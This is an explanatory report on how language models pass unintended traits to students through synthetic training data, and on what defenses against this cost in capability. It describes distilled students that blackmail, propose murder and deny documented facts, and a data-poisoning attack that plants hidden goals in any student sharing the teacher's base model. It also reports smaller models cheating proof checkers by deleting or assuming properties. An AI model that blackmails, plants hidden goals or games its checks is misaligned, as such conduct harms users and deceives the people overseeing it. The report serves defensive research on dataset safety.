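# What defenses against teacher-borne traits cost the builders of open synthetic datasets

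## What is a teacher-borne trait, and what are the three defenses?

A synthetic instruction dataset is a collection of prompts, each paired with an answer that a language model wrote. Developers use these datasets to turn a raw language model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions, writes code or solves math problems. The model that wrote the answers is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. Researchers call this training distillation, and it is a cheap way to get a small model to do much of what a large one does.

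A teacher-borne trait is a preference, bias or harmful behavior that a student model acquires from its teacher's answers without anyone intending to teach it. Some of these traits are trivial, such as a favorite animal, but researchers have also seen students acquire a habit of denying documented facts about Tiananmen and a willingness to blackmail.

### From prompts to a trained student

A dataset builder starts with prompts, which may come from real users, older datasets or another model. The builder sends each prompt to the teacher, collects the answers, and usually throws out those that are wrong, malformed or offensive. The builder then posts the rest on a hub such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download it. Some builders also publish their methods. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) offered "data recipes" for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought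 before they answer.

A fine-tuner then downloads the dataset and runs supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, on an existing model. For each prompt in the dataset, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make the teacher's answer a little more probable.

The open model Olmo 3 is a typical product of this process. Its SFT answers came from two other developers' reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, according to Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*. Conmy (2026), in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, later sampled 20,000 prompts from the Olmo 3 mix, had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer them, and fine-tuned a small Qwen model from Alibaba on the result. Keeping the prompts and having another model write new answers is called regeneration.

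### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave the best-known demonstration of a teacher-borne trait in *Subliminal Learning*, which *Nature* published in April 2026. They use the term "subliminal learning" for cases where a trait passes through data whose meaning is unrelated to the trait.

The researchers started with OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano model. They made the teacher by giving the model an instruction saying that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. According to Graphcore's *Subliminal Learning*, each answer contained one to ten whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a filter discarded anything that broke the format. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, without the owl instruction, on the numbers and asked it about its favorite animal in 50 different wordings.

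The student named the teacher's favorite more than 60% of the time. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favorite, did so 12% of the time, according to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The control rules out the possibility that training on lists of numbers alone makes a model name owls more often. The effect also appeared with other animals, trees, and teachers that wrote code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers.

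The same setup also passed on misalignment, a tendency to give malicious or dangerous answers, from a teacher that had earlier been trained on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but the student still gave more harmful answers than the controls. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (2026) reports that one student, asked what it would do as ruler of the world, proposed eliminating humanity. It also advised a user who was tired of her husband to murder him in his sleep. In the variant closest to a real open dataset, the misaligned teacher wrote out reasoning for math problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions with harmless-looking reasoning. The student trained on these solutions also became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

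In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suggested that the filters might have missed something. Cloud replied that even the model that generated the numbers could not tell owl numbers from others better than chance. Prompted classifiers also failed, as did the researchers when they read many examples themselves. The more persuasive evidence is that the effect mostly vanished when teacher and student came from different base models, since a leftover reference to owls should affect any student.

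Favorite animals are simple traits, and not every trait transfers. In a discussion of the work, Cloud and colleagues mentioned that they had failed to transmit wealth-seeking behavior. Subliminal learning differs from model collapse, the decay that sets in when models train on model-written text over several generations. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, point out that subliminal learning takes only one round of distillation and need not make the student any worse at its tasks. A builder who checks only benchmark scores could therefore miss it.

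### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start with identical weights. Suppose the teacher then changes slightly, for example through one small training step toward a preference for owls. If the student now takes a sufficiently small step toward imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, that step cannot move it away from the teacher. Except in a contrived case, the step moves the student closer to the teacher, including in its preference for owls.

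The reasoning is short if squared error measures how far the student's outputs are from the teacher's. Call the teacher's small change in weights d and the student's small change s. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into the resulting change in outputs on the training inputs. Then, to a first approximation, s is proportional to the average of JᵀJd, and so

s · d ∝ average of ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

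A square cannot be negative, so the student's step never points against the teacher's step, d. Because d moved the teacher toward loving owls, any step with a positive component along d also moves the student some way toward loving owls. The choice of training inputs affects how far the student moves but cannot reverse its direction. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because the same change in weights no longer has the same effect on both.

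Scientific American compares this to pushpins joined by strings, where pulling one string of the student's network into the teacher's position drags the others along.

The theorem guarantees the direction of the student's shift but not its size, so, as one reader correctly objected, the shift could be too small to matter. The theorem also assumes single training steps, no filtering, and a student that sees the teacher's full output probabilities instead of sampled text. None of these assumptions holds for a real dataset. Cloud and colleagues conceded that the theorem alone would not have led them to predict their results. But it does explain why a shared starting point should matter, and a toy experiment supports this. In that experiment, a small image classifier learned to recognize handwritten digits from a teacher with the same starting weights, although its training included no images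 of digits and none of the teacher's outputs for the digit classes.

Newer work suggests that the signal is specific to each model. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used no teacher and trained Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B on random numbers. They calculated which numbers pushed the model away from naming the elephant as its favorite animal, and had the training ignore the worst 27%. Elephant answers rose from 17% to 80%. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between random seeds and data orders within one training recipe. Long and Paulo say they are unsure why the method works, but these differences are what one would expect if the signal works only on a particular set of weights.

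### Two routes into the student

Builders could easily prevent this by never training a student on answers from its own base model, but traits can also travel in a second way.

Cloud and colleagues found the shared-weights route, in which a statistical pattern in the teacher's outputs, meaningless to a human reader, shifts a student that started from the same weights as the teacher. The content route doesn't require shared weights. The teacher's answers are slanted in what they include, their reasoning or their tone, and any student that can learn from the answers can also learn the slant.

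Google DeepMind's interpretability team found good evidence for the content route. They trained a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had not yet gone through SFT on answers to a fixed set of 10,000 Olmo prompts, varying only the source of the answers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, the student tended to doubt that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a staged test. With Olmo's original answers, both traits largely disappeared. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro have different starting weights, so the shared-weights route is a poor explanation.

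Blackmail depended on role-play. The team picked out the 540 prompts where either set of answers involved playing a role. Deleting those prompts had almost no effect on blackmail, but replacing Gemini's answers to them with Olmo's removed it. The team thinks Gemini blackmails because it is inclined to play roles, and that a student which inherits the inclination inherits the blackmail. If so, a filter that searches for blackmail would miss its cause. A third trait, expressions of distress after repeated correction, fell when the prompts changed and hardly depended on the teacher, so not every bad habit of a student is teacher-borne.

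Conmy found that traits can pass from one model family to another. After training on answers from Google's Gemma 4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super blackmailed in about 26% of trials, up from about 5%. A small Llama model trained on Qwen's answers denied about 35% of documented facts on subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs, up from about 1% before training. Conmy had removed the 4 of the 20,000 training answers that a classifier flagged as touching on sensitive Chinese topics.

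"Content" may not be an accurate name for the cause, because nobody has yet shown which words carried the censorship into Llama. Conmy lists this as an open question, with political material in general as one possible cause. The safest definition of the content route is therefore any transmission that does not depend on shared starting weights.

Some cases are hard to classify. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had an animal-loving GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase sentences about unrelated things, and discarded any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. A second copy of the model, trained on the paraphrases, named dolphins 19 percentage points more often than a control did, and 18 points more often even when the sentences insulted dolphins. Of the five animals they tried, only dolphins and eagles showed a strong effect. The shared-weights route is the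 likelier explanation, because the meaning was fixed and both models had the same weights. But the paraphrases were ordinary prose, which can also carry a trait through its content, and nobody has settled the question by giving the same paraphrases to a student from another model family.

### The three defenses

**A weaker trusted model writes the answers.** A trusted model is one the builder has reason to think free of the unwanted trait, whatever its ability. The builder uses it as the teacher for a new dataset, or to regenerate the answers in an existing one. This can block both routes, because the suspect teacher no longer contributes any text. Even partial regeneration helps. When Conmy had Qwen3.5-9B rewrite the 4% of Gemma's answers that involved role-play, Nemotron's blackmail rate fell from about 26% to 8.7%, while deleting the same prompts had no effect. But trust applies to only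 one trait at a time. Qwen3.5-9B, the clean teacher in that experiment, was also the source of the censorship that passed into Llama. Gemma 3 27B, the honest teacher on Chinese topics, was the source of the negative emotion in another of Conmy's experiments.

**Several teachers write the answers.** In multi-teacher mixing, the builder divides the prompts among teachers, so that each one's quirks make up only part of the data. This weakens both routes to a degree that depends on the trait, but closes neither. As Google DeepMind randomly replaced more of Olmo's answers with Gemini's, date confusion rose smoothly, but blackmail appeared with a smaller share of Gemini data. Gemini's answers to just 89 of the 10,000 prompts, all involving refusals, were enough to increase blackmail. Consensus distillation is stricter, because the student trains on answers generated only from what several teachers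 agree on. That should remove a slant peculiar to one teacher, but not one they all share. It should also disrupt the shared-weights signal, provided the model writing up the consensus does not share the student's base model.

**The student comes from a different model family.** The fine-tuner leaves the data unchanged and picks a student from outside the teacher's family. This blocks the shared-weights route but not the content route, as Conmy's results show. It is most useful against a deliberate attack. Oskar Hollinsworth of the nonprofit FAR.AI, who reviewed the owl paper for *Nature*, described one to Live Science in which someone trains a hidden goal into a model and publishes useful fine-tuning data from it, which plants the goal in any student with the same base model. Family names are only a rough guide to which students are exposed, because two models from one family can have different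 starting weights, as the two Gemini models do, and developers sometimes build a model with a new name on an old base.

### What counts as a cost

The cost that people ask about first is lost ability. The capability penalty of a defense is

capability penalty = score of the student trained on the default data − score of the student trained on the defended data

with both scores in points on the same benchmark. If a student scores 70 after training on the original answers and 66 after training on regenerated ones, the penalty is 4 points. It can also be negative, when the defended data happen to teach better.

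The subtraction is meaningful only if the prompts, the number of examples, the student and the training settings all stay the same. A weaker teacher solves fewer of the hard problems, so a builder who discards wrong answers ends up with a smaller and easier dataset, and the measured gap then reflects both worse answers and fewer of them. Results can also vary by chance. In Conmy's experiments, the blackmail rate ranged from 21% to 31% across three runs that differed only in their random seed. That rate measures a trait and is not a benchmark score, but the variation is a good reason to distrust a penalty of a point or two from a single pair of runs.

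The formula does not count compute or human effort. Compute goes to generating answers again, running several teachers instead of one, and training extra students to check the result. Builders usually measure it in GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for one hour), though those who rent a model through a paid service see a bill instead. The human effort includes choosing a trusted model, testing it for the trait, reconciling the formats of different teachers, and redoing the filtering.

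The formula doesn't work for a cross-family student, because this defense changes the student and leaves the data alone. If a Llama student scores lower than a Qwen student on the same Qwen-written answers, the gap may come from the mismatch between families, or Llama may have been the weaker model before training. Comparing each student with its own score before training helps somewhat, but a weak model has more room to improve than a strong one. A weak student can also make the defense look more protective than it is. In one of Conmy's tests, a 3-billion-parameter Llama student almost never blackmailed after training on Gemma's answers, but nearly half of its outputs had degenerated into gibberish, and Conmy concluded that the model was mostly too small to carry out the scenario at all.

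## What does a student lose when a weaker trusted model writes the answers?

The benchmark gap between the trusted model and the default teacher has been a poor predictor of how much capability the student loses. In several comparisons, the weaker teacher produced the better student. On very hard tasks, though, switching to a weaker teacher has eliminated nearly everything the student would have learned.

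### Weaker teachers with better students

Guha and colleagues ran into this while choosing a teacher for their OpenThoughts dataset. They compared DeepSeek-R1, the standard choice at the time, with QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 31,600 answers from each teacher and averaged each copy's scores on eight math, code and science benchmarks.

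R1 was the stronger model, beating QwQ by 9 points on a competitive programming benchmark, 8 on graduate-level science questions and 23 on problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. But QwQ's students did better overall, by 1.9 points when the training questions were about code (44.2 against 42.3) and by 2.6 when they were about math (44.2 against 41.6). A builder who gave up R1 for QwQ would therefore have ended up with a better student. The standard errors are about half a point, so noise in the tests is an unlikely explanation. However, after training on math questions, QwQ's student scored 4 points lower on code than R1's did.

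QwQ may have had an advantage because it comes from the same developer as the student, which could make its answers easier for the student to imitate. Phi-4-reasoning-plus was a much worse teacher than R1. Its students averaged 13.3 points below R1's on the code questions and 11 below on the math questions. After training on its answers to code questions, the student scored 0.5 on the code benchmarks. A score that low probably reflects something other than poor programming, such as a format that the tests could not read, but a builder who had trusted Phi would still have ended up with a much weaker student.

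The OpenThoughts project later repeated the comparison for agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 10,000 trajectories from each of five teachers. A trajectory is the full record of a model's attempt at a task, including its commands and the computer's output. The researchers tested the students on fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified) and on two sets of command-line tasks (OT-TBLite and Terminal-Bench 2.0). The GLM models come from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Kimi comes from its competitor Moonshot AI. "Quantized" means that the researchers ran a compressed version of the model.

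| Teacher | SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | OT-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Plain average | Standardized average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 (quantized) | 28.0 ± 1.8 | 17.9 ± 1.6 | 8.6 ± 1.4 | 18.2 | +0.73 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3 ± 1.8 | 14.2 ± 1.5 | 8.2 ± 1.1 | 18.6 | +0.66 |
| GLM 5 | 33.0 ± 1.6 | 14.3 ± 1.8 | 7.5 ± 1.2 | 18.3 | +0.66 |
| GLM 4.6 (quantized) | 26.0 ± 1.7 | 17.0 ± 1.8 | 6.4 ± 1.2 | 16.5 | +0.08 |
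| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7 ± 1.3 | 10.4 ± 1.6 | 3.8 ± 1.0 | 11.9 | −1.47 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the five models on these benchmarks but by a wide margin the worst teacher. Its student averaged 11.9, against 18.2 for the student of GLM 4.7. Without any of this training, Qwen3-8B averaged 2.7. Raoof and colleagues put GLM 4.7 first because they rescaled each benchmark before averaging, so that all three benchmarks counted equally. On plain averages, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5 are slightly ahead, so it seems fairest to call the three models a tie. The errors in the table come from testing the same students repeatedly, so they don't include variation between training runs.

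Whether a builder gains by switching teachers depends on the default teacher. Moving from GPT-5.3-Codex to GLM 4.7 gains 6.2 points. Moving from Kimi K2.5 loses 0.4 points with GLM 4.7 and 2.1 with GLM 4.6, both small losses and roughly as expected.

### Why a strong solver can teach badly

One possible reason GPT-5.3-Codex did poorly is that its reasoning is hidden. According to *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), many of the most advanced models do not expose their full chain of thought, which limits their use as teachers in SFT. A student that sees only the commands and conclusions has to infer how the teacher reached them. If this is the cause, the result depends more on how much of the reasoning the student sees than on the teacher's strength. That would still favor the defense, since a trusted model that runs on the builder's own machines shows all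 its reasoning.

Hidden reasoning cannot fully explain why some teachers produce better students than others, because teachers that show their reasoning differ too. Wrong answers cannot fully explain it either. In *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) kept only the math questions that all nine of their teachers had answered correctly, then trained Qwen2.5 students of three sizes on each teacher's answers. Teachers with higher test accuracy still did not consistently produce students with higher test accuracy.

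*Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* made a similar comparison at a much larger scale, using verified answers to the same 1.89 million queries from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and a model called AM-Thinking-v1. Students trained on AM-Thinking-v1's answers did best on every benchmark, reaching 84.3 on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American math competition. Those answers varied more in length than the other two models' answers and were easier for a language model to predict.

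Hu and colleagues try to explain such differences by how much an answer forces the student to change. Two correct answers to one question can differ greatly here, because one may use steps and phrasing that the student already finds natural. The exact measure is the size of the gradient, the adjustment to the student's weights that training on the answer would call for. For one weight matrix,

‖gradient‖² = sum over all pairs of tokens i, j of (zᵢ · zⱼ)(gᵢ · gⱼ)

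A token is a word or a piece of one, zᵢ is the student's internal representation of token i, and gᵢ is the error signal at that token. The sum is large when many tokens with similar representations produce errors that push the weights the same way. Computing the error signals for every candidate answer is expensive, so Hu and colleagues approximate them by how surprising the student finds the text:

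cost = (1 − λ) · d_A² · ‖μ_A‖² + λ · d_A · d_Q · (μ_A · μ_Q)

Here d_A is the student's average surprise per token of the answer (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token), and d_Q is the same for the question. The vectors μ_A and μ_Q are the average token representations of the answer and the question, with each token's vector scaled to length one before averaging, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The approximation ranks answers much as the exact gradient does, with average rank correlations of 0.78 for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student and 0.84 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Neither figure measures how well the rankings predict the student's final performance.

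For each math question, the team gathered correct answers from a pool of 30 teachers, sorted them by cost, and drew one at random from the fifth with the lowest cost. After training the student on these answers, they recomputed the costs and repeated the process twice. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 60.3 over six benchmarks, compared with 56.8 for the best rival selection method. The gains for two Llama students were about 4 points.

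A builder who trusts only one of the 30 teachers can still use the same method to choose among several answers from that model. In the experiment on general instructions, all ten candidate answers came from Llama-3.3-70B. Selecting among them with this method raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student to 68.6 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, compared with 62.7 for the next best method. The margin was less than a point for the two smaller Qwen students. So a builder might recover some of the lost performance by having the trusted model answer each prompt several times and selecting among the answers, but shouldn't count on gaining 6 points.

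*In Good GRACEs*, by Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, introduces GRACE, a score that uses the student's gradients to rank teachers without training the student. On two sets of math problems, the score's correlation with the student's final performance reached 86%, and the teacher it picked brought students within 0.3% of the best achievable result. It did better than ranking teachers by their own accuracy. A builder with three or four trusted candidates could use a score like this to choose among them.

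Most of this work concerns math and code in English, but for *Polyglot Teachers*, Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026) had ten teachers write training data in Arabic, Czech, German, Indonesian, Japanese and Spanish. They fine-tuned 240 students, mainly from the base model Olmo 3 7B. Each teacher's score combined the quality of its data with its students' improvement on cultural knowledge, math and chat. Google's Gemma 3 27B came first with 0.73. Gemma 3 4B scored 0.47, well ahead of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which is more than 17 times its size and scored 0.14.

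Neither a teacher's size nor its average benchmark performance predicted the score. A one-unit rise in the logarithm of size was associated with an increase of 0.053 (standard error 0.080), and the estimate for benchmark performance was 1.39 (standard error 2.20). Measurable properties of the data, such as the fluency and diversity of the responses and the length of the prompts, were much better predictors and accounted for about two thirds of the variation in student performance on held-out data.

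Size may still matter, because with only ten teachers and an error that wide, the analysis could miss a real effect. Within the Gemma family the scores rise steadily with size, from 0.47 to 0.60 to 0.73, and the larger Llama beat the smaller one by half a point. The results suggest that differences between developers can outweigh differences in size, and that a builder who trusts a family of models should still use a large one. The score can't be converted into a capability penalty, because half of it measures the data instead of the student.

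*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) provides some evidence that a weaker teacher can help a stronger student even during pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from raw text. Stronger teachers did not always produce better students, though the pattern depended on the type of test.

### When weakness is expensive

The worst result for a weaker teacher comes from proofs about software. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes VeruSyn, a dataset for teaching models to use Verus, which checks mathematical proofs that Rust programs do what they should. The dataset includes 4,557 examples from logs of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searching for proofs. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, fine-tuned on the dataset, solved 39% of 560 tasks from real systems software when given 100 attempts at each. When the logs came from OpenAI's smaller o4-mini instead, the student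 solved 15%. With extra rounds of debugging, the figures were 49% and 22%.

Those are losses of 24 and 27 points. The student gained almost nothing from the o4-mini logs, since a student that had seen no logs solved 15%, or 20% with debugging. This is not very surprising, given that o4-mini itself solved only 15% of the tasks in 100 attempts, while Sonnet solved 46%.

The 24-point loss probably reflects fewer examples as well as worse ones. The researchers kept only logs that ended in a valid proof. Sonnet, with one try at each of 2,000 fairly simple programs, succeeded on 871, and o4-mini presumably succeeded on fewer. If o4-mini's dataset was smaller, the 24 points overstate the penalty, which is defined with dataset size held equal. They are still a fair estimate of what the builder would lose in practice.

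In another part of the same project, the student lost nothing by learning from a weak teacher. The rest of the dataset, 6.9 million verified programs, came from a fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B. On 150 small algorithmic programs, a student trained only on this material solved 79% in 100 attempts, compared with Sonnet's 72%. Adding Sonnet's logs lowered the student's result to 75% and its first-attempt success from 57% to 18%. The tasks were easy enough for the weak model to get many of them right, and the checker removed its wrong answers.

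The difference between these cases is largely arithmetic. Suppose a teacher solves a given problem with probability p on each try, and the builder allows k independent tries. The chance of getting at least one correct answer is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a teacher solves a type of problem 20% of the time, 16 independent tries will produce a correct answer for 97% of such problems. If it succeeds 1% of the time, they will do so for only 15%. The true figures are lower because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. More tries can make up for moderate weakness, but the hardest problems will be missing from the dataset if the teacher almost never solves them.

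In Hu and colleagues' experiment, all nine teachers agreed on the right answer to 90% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The figure fell to 66% on MATH, which has competition problems, and to 29% on the harder DeepScaleR set. Any single teacher would do better, but a builder who keeps only correct answers can expect to lose many more prompts from a hard dataset than from an easy one.

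Filtering for correct answers may not always be worth it. When Guha and colleagues used a GPT model to judge and filter R1's answers to math questions, the students averaged 40.0, compared with 41.6 when they discarded answers at random. That finding should carry over only partly to a weak teacher, whose answers would contain far more errors.

A student also learns less when the trusted model's answers are short. Raoof and colleagues trained students that averaged 19.9 after removing trajectories with fewer than five turns, compared with 18.4 after removing only attempts that timed out. The advantage remained when the total amount of text was the same. The VeruSyn team tried GPT, Gemini and Claude models and thought Claude Sonnet's logs were unusually informative because they included detailed reasoning for each action. A trusted model that jumps to the answer, or whose developer hides the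 steps, is therefore a poor choice even if its answers are right.

A student trained on a competent weaker teacher's answers may well lose nothing on everyday chat, grade-school math and routine code, but it is likely to lose a lot on problems at the edge of what the strongest models can do.

### The price of trust

These comparisons flatter the defense in one respect. Guha, Raoof and their colleagues were free to try several teachers and keep the best, but a builder who wants protection has to choose from the models they can vouch for, and the best teacher may not be one of them. It helps to split the penalty in two, with each name standing for the score of that teacher's student:

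penalty = (default − best weaker teacher) + (best weaker teacher − trusted teacher)

The first bracket is the loss from using a weaker teacher, and the second is the loss from using only trusted teachers. For example, if Phi-4-reasoning-plus were the only model the builder trusted, the OpenThoughts results on code questions would give a first loss of 42.3 − 44.2, or −1.9 points, and a second of 44.2 − 29.0, or 15.2 points. The total loss would be 13.3 points, all of it due to the short list of acceptable teachers.

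This is an extreme example, but it shows why "weaker teachers are often fine" does not settle the matter. Neither QwQ nor GLM 4.7 was chosen because of evidence that it was free of unwanted traits. QwQ belongs to the Qwen family, and Conmy's Llama student learned to deny facts about Tiananmen from a Qwen model's answers.

### What can trust rest on?

A weaker teacher can itself be the source of a bad trait. A small model seems less likely to have dangerous ambitions, or at least less able to act on them, but bad habits do not require much ability. The VeruSyn researchers found that smaller models were especially prone to cheat on proofs. They deleted the property they were supposed to prove, declared it true by assumption, or inserted an endless loop so that the checker never reached the difficult part. The researchers had to build an automatic filter and warned that, without it, the students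 would cheat more and more.

Open training data is a better basis for trust, because anyone can check it for obviously harmful material and, more usefully, trace which other models wrote it. Olmo 3's fine-tuning answers, for example, came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, whose training data are not open. Anyone who trusts Olmo 3 because its data are open is therefore also trusting those two models. Inspection also cannot rule out subliminal learning, as the owl experiment showed.

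Olmo also shows how choosing a trusted teacher can interfere with the rest of the defense. Miranda and colleagues tested an instruction-tuned Olmo 3 7B as a teacher for students from four base models. It ranked second of twelve teachers when the student was built on Olmo 3 7B, and tenth for each of the other three base models. It worked well only when the student shared its base model, which is also when traits can pass through the shared-weights route. That does no harm if the teacher is clean, but the builder is then relying entirely on its being clean.

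An audit can replace some of this guesswork with measurement. The auditor puts the candidate through many situations in which the unwanted trait might appear and counts how often it does. If a model shows a trait with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing nothing in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so 300 clean trials only rule out rates above about 1%, and only in the situations the auditor tried. Qwen3.5-9B would have passed as a clean teacher in an audit for blackmail but presumably failed one for political censorship.

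Auditing a student would be more informative, because builders care about what gets passed on. A teacher can pass on a disposition, such as an eagerness for role-play, that looks harmless until it causes harm in a situation the student later encounters. To run the audit, the builder has the candidate teacher answer a sample of the prompts, fine-tunes a small model on the answers, and tests that model for the trait. A clean result is meaningful only if the small model is capable enough to show the trait.

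Using a model from a known developer is a reasonable defense against sabotage by an anonymous uploader. A company with a reputation and customers has reasons not to plant a hidden goal in its model, and it can be held responsible if one is found. This does little to prevent accidents, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers teaching blackmail, which Google presumably did not intend.

A model's nationality is not evidence that its answers are free of unwanted traits. In Conmy's and Google DeepMind's experiments, American models wrote the answers that taught blackmail, and a Chinese model wrote the replacements that reduced it. Nationality may still suggest what to test for, since Chinese models have often avoided subjects that their government censors, but it is less informative when an American model such as Olmo 3 has learned from Chinese teachers.

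People who insist on an American model, or on one they can run themselves, have fewer teachers to choose from. The teacher comparisons show that how far those models trail on general benchmarks poorly predicts how much a student loses. The same lag could make a student much worse on the hardest problems and no worse on the rest.

A builder can also run and audit a model with open weights but still be unable to trace which other models wrote its training data. Raoof and colleagues point out, for example, that DeepSeek released the weights of its V4 model with a paper of more than 50 pages, of which two paragraphs describe the training data. Far fewer models have public training data as well as public weights, which shortens the list further.

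### What the builder gets in return

The protection depends on which traits the trusted model has. If it lacks the original teacher's trait, a fully regenerated dataset should lack it too, and the student should not acquire it by either route. But if the trusted model has a different trait that nobody tested for, the new answers may pass that one on instead. Using a single trusted teacher also makes the dataset uniform, so any trait the teacher has affects every answer.

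Partial regeneration looks like the best option when the builder knows which prompts matter. In Conmy's blackmail experiment, having Qwen3.5-9B rewrite 4% of Gemma's answers undid roughly four fifths of the increase in Nemotron's blackmail rate. Any penalty from Qwen's weakness should be small when it affects so few answers, unless those prompts teach a skill that the others do not. The prompts that mattered for blackmail were the ones involving role-play, but nobody knows which prompts passed censorship from Qwen to Llama, so there the builder would have to regenerate every answer and accept the full penalty.

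The size of that penalty is still guesswork. The OpenThoughts, VeruSyn and multilingual teams compared teachers by what their students could do, and did not set out to remove a trait. Conmy and Google DeepMind replaced teachers to change a trait, but used different students and prompts. None of these experiments pairs a capability penalty with a measured reduction in a trait for the same change of teacher. An ordinary experiment could measure both by training one student on the original answers and another on the regenerated answers, then running the same benchmarks and trait tests on each.

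## What does it cost to draw on several teachers?

A builder who cannot vouch for any single model can mix the answers of several with little loss in student performance. In the most direct comparison, students trained on mixed answers usually scored a point or two below those trained on the single teacher that suited them best, and mostly scored slightly above those trained on the strongest teacher. But mixing only dilutes traits, and it exposes the student to those of every teacher used. Consensus distillation can remove them, but it takes more work and can also remove skills that only some of the teachers have.

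### Dividing the prompts

*Find Your Optimal Teacher* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested plain mixing as a baseline for PerSyn, a more elaborate method that gives each prompt to the teacher whose answer should help a particular student most. The study had 19 candidate teachers for general instructions, from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and 15 for math.

PerSyn ranks the teachers' answers to a prompt by

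score = 0.6 × quality + 0.4 × learnability

For general instructions, quality is the score from a reward model, which is trained to judge answers. For math, quality is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Learnability is the average log-probability that the student assigns to each token of the answer, so it is high when the student predicts the text well.

Ranking every answer this way would mean having 19 teachers answer all 50,000 instruction prompts, which comes to 950,000 answers. Zhang and colleagues had every teacher answer only 2,500 prompts and used the rankings to train a router, a small Qwen model that reads a prompt and gives each teacher a score. They fitted these scores to pairs of teachers:

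probability that B's answer ranks above A's = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of B − score of A))

The router then assigns each prompt to the teacher with the highest score, and only that teacher answers it.

The simplest alternative is a random mix, in which a randomly chosen teacher answers each prompt. Zhang and colleagues also tried using a single teacher throughout: the strongest one (Llama-3.1-405B for instructions and DeepSeek-R1 for math), a strong one from the student's own family, or the one that best balanced answer quality and compatibility with the student. The scores below are averages over six benchmarks, three of them in math.

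| Student | Strongest teacher | Strong teacher from student's family | Best-matched teacher | Random mix | PerSyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28.5 | 32.0 | 32.8 | 30.8 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.8 | 48.6 | 49.2 | 47.8 | 50.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 28.5 | 29.6 | 31.4 | 29.8 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.4 | 56.6 | 57.2 | 55.4 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.4 | 30.9 | 33.0 | 31.8 | 34.8 |

A builder who switched from the strongest teacher to a random mix would have lost nothing overall and gained up to 2.2 points, while one who switched from the best-matched teacher would have lost 1.2 to 2.0 points. On general instructions, four larger students, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, scored 0.9 to 2.3 points higher with the mix than with the strongest teacher, and 0.4 to 2.7 points lower than with the best-matched one. A one-point gap could be noise for any one student, but all nine students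 scored lower with the mix than with the best-matched teacher.

For the three smallest students, comparison with the strongest teacher, DeepSeek-R1, makes mixing look better than it is. Students trained on DeepSeek-R1's long chains of reasoning often repeated themselves without reaching an answer, and these three scored higher on all three math benchmarks with every alternative. The two 3-billion-parameter students did slightly worse in math with the random mix than with DeepSeek-R1, but their gains on general instructions made up for it.

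PerSyn beat the random mix by about 3 points, but it looks like a poor choice for a builder who wants protection from teacher-borne traits. Its learnability score favors text to which the student already assigns high probability, and therefore teachers that resemble the student. For the Qwen2.5-3B student, the router assigned more instruction prompts to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct than to the 7-, 14- or 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models or to Llama-3.1-405B. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct has the same base model as the student, and that pairing is the most susceptible to subliminal learning.

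Routing also tends to send similar prompts to the same teacher. If one teacher writes all the role-play, its role-playing habits reach the student undiluted, even if it wrote only a small share of the dataset.

PerSyn is also awkward for open datasets because it needs a separate router for each student, and a builder who posts a dataset on a hub doesn't know which students will be trained on it. Training the router also takes extra answers. For 50,000 instruction prompts, the builder needs about 95,000 answers: 47,500 to train the router (19 teachers times 2,500 prompts) and one for each of the other 47,500 prompts. For the 10,000 math prompts, the same calculation gives 45,000. Random mixing needs only one answer per prompt, the same as a single teacher.

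### Does dilution remove a trait?

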